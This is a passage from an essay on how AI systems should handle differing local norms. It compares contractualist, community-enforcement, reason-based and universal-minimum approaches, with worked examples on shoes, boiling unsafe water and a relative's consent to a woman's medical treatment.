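Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model suggests that machines that never react to a breach can weaken rules most people still uphold, so staying out of enforcement doesn't solve the problem. If villagers count the machines as members of the village, the designers will influence the outcome whichever policy they choose.

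### Follow norms that people could agree to

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging norms by whether the people affected could agree to them, an idea philosophers call *contractualism*. People would negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, so a self-driving car and a personal assistant would follow different ones. Ideally, the designers could justify these standards to everyone affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

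The proposal is an alternative to adding up preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a planner and everyone it serves satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the planner always prefers what everyone prefers, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*U*<sub>*n*</sub>.

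Harsanyi argued for equal weights. Suppose a rule benefits seven people by 1 each and harms three people by 2 each. With equal weights, the total is 7 − 6 = 1, so the planner keeps the rule. If the three count double, the total is 7 − 12 = −5, so the planner drops it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that any such comparison between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

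One proposal is to give priority to the people a harm affects most, who also tend to know more about it. In serious disagreements, a system might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Some people might also have a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but copyright holders could reasonably reject it.

Since people may never agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system can follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated, which also saves the time and expense of real negotiations. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can use its own norms. Where it could do serious harm, they hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards, since agreeing on a few principles is easier than ranking every possible outcome. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes that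 AI systems use approximations of an ideal agreement, as people do, because working one out is seldom possible.

Appealing to imagined agreement is the weakest of these answers, because the result depends on how the designer imagines the parties. Suppose a woman has always been told to defer to her husband. A system may conclude that she accepts his authority if it predicts what she would say in front of him, but that she rejects it if it imagines her free of pressure. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* argues that contractualism prevents one party from imposing its view on the others, but this is true only if the system can reliably find out what the less powerful party thinks.

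### Keep a small universal minimum

The last approach is to fix a few protections everywhere and let local custom decide the rest. Similarly, *Question 6*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), proposes that AI could support democratic deliberation, especially about values "beyond basic human rights and legal compliance", which implies that rights and law are a minimum.

A fixed minimum makes most sense for rare, catastrophic errors. If *A* is 10,000 and *B* is 5, the threshold is about 0.05%, and no learner could estimate *p* accurately enough to justify dropping the rule. A fixed list also applies when the system has misread the local norms. Most participants in the seven societies Fessler and colleagues studied still condemned acts such as rape and wife-beating when an important person approved of them, which is some evidence that people would accept such a list.

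The list is hard to write. Nearly everyone would accept one as short as "Do no serious harm", but people disagree about whether a widow who eats fish harms her husband's spirit. A longer list would settle more cases but would be more likely to impose its writers' customs on everyone else. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) raises this concern about the written principles that AI companies train their models on, because particular groups write them. Rights and law can also conflict, for instance where the law requires a husband's consent to his wife's treatment.

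Supporters can reply that a system without a written minimum still has values, absorbed from its training data or the people who rated its answers. Pourdavood calls written principles a transparent alternative to relying on human feedback alone. People in another country can read a published list and object to it, whereas they may not notice a bias in the training data until the system offends someone. But publication doesn't give them power to change the list.

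### Who decides what counts as welfare

The decision rule involves a value judgement, because whoever sets *A* and *B* has to decide what counts as a loss. If the designers also count the offence that local people take when a machine imposes a foreign rule on them, *B* might rise from 5 to 20. With *A* still at 20, the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares democratic approaches, in which the people affected decide what constrains an AI system, with approaches that defer to experts on moral questions. Experts and the people affected could also divide the work. Doctors and engineers are better placed than voters to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a town's tap water carries disease, but they have no special authority on how much a family's offence should count against a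 child's risk of illness. If the people affected decide how to weigh the two by majority vote, though, they can outvote the person most at risk.

AI companies have begun to consult the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its existing guidelines, and changed some of the guidelines where they disagreed. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

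These consultations bring in outside views, but the companies still write the final text. The consultations are also small. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over the world's countries, there would be about five from each, far too few to learn what women in one region think of a rule their husbands support. Consulting clergy and scholars has a different weakness, since they may not bear the burdens of the traditions they speak for.

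### What companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave, which address local customs mostly through general principles. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that people across ethical traditions will find its model Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". The passage puts skill in particular situations ahead of ethical theory. A model that insulted its hosts over a custom about shoes would fall short of that hope, but the passage doesn't settle what the model should do when people in one tradition consider an act sensible and people in another consider it cruel. Anthropic adds that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a model built for a care robot might need its own guidance.

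OpenAI relies more on instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, which publicly describes how OpenAI intends them to behave, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, since revised, also aimed to prevent models from causing serious harm to users or others.

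Together, these principles resemble a universal minimum with local variation above it, except that the variation comes from whoever gives the instructions. A developer in Japan could tell a household robot to ask guests to remove their shoes. But a hospital could use the same mechanism to require a husband's consent, and the model's response would depend on whether its guidelines treated this as a serious harm to the patient.

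### Shoes, boiled water and a relative's consent

The table compares the four approaches on three norms. In each case, the robot comes from a culture with a different practice.

| Approach | Local people keep their shoes on indoors | Local people drink unsafe water without boiling it | Local people require a male relative's consent to a woman's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work out local rules from the reasons** | Allow shoes and mop the floor | Boil the water | Find out what the rule does, and serve any useful purpose another way |
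| **Follow what the community enforces** | Allow shoes | No reason to boil it | Ask the relative |
| **Follow what people could agree to** | Allow shoes | Boil it, if the household would agree once informed | Let the woman decide, since she could reasonably reject the rule |
| **Keep a universal minimum** | Allow shoes | Boil it, if the minimum covers serious illness | Let the woman decide, if the minimum covers control over one's own body |

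All four approaches let guests keep their shoes on. They could still lead to different behavior toward a family that moved from the robot's source culture and takes its shoes off at home. A robot that follows the community has to choose between the town's custom and the household's, whereas one that looks for agreement would ask the family, because hardly anyone else is affected.

The four approaches disagree about boiling water only when local practice is unsafe. If everyone boils unsafe water, all four recommend boiling it, and if the water is safe, none of them requires it. A robot that doesn't yet know whether the water is safe can use the decision rule. If illness is 500 times as bad as needless boiling, the robot should boil the water whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. If that chance is 2%, the robot should boil the water until someone tests it. A community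 that has never boiled its water is unlikely to punish a robot for doing so.

The approaches disagree about the consent rule even when everyone knows the facts. They would all drop the rule if a robot brought it to a place that didn't have it. But where local people enforce it, a system that simply follows them would let the relative veto the woman's treatment. A system that looks for the reasons behind the rule might discover that the relative usually pays the bill and drives her home. It could then arrange payment and transport with her permission, keeping the useful part of his involvement without the veto. If the rule serves only to preserve his authority, it does not benefit her.

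Ignoring the rule can also hurt her, because her family may punish her for it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting for consent does her 30 units of harm, and that going ahead without it carries a 20% chance of retaliation that would do her 100 units. The expected harm of going ahead is 20, so it is better than waiting. If the chance of retaliation is 40%, the expected harm is 40 and waiting is better. She probably knows her relatives better than the system does, so the system should ask her in private before it contacts any of them.
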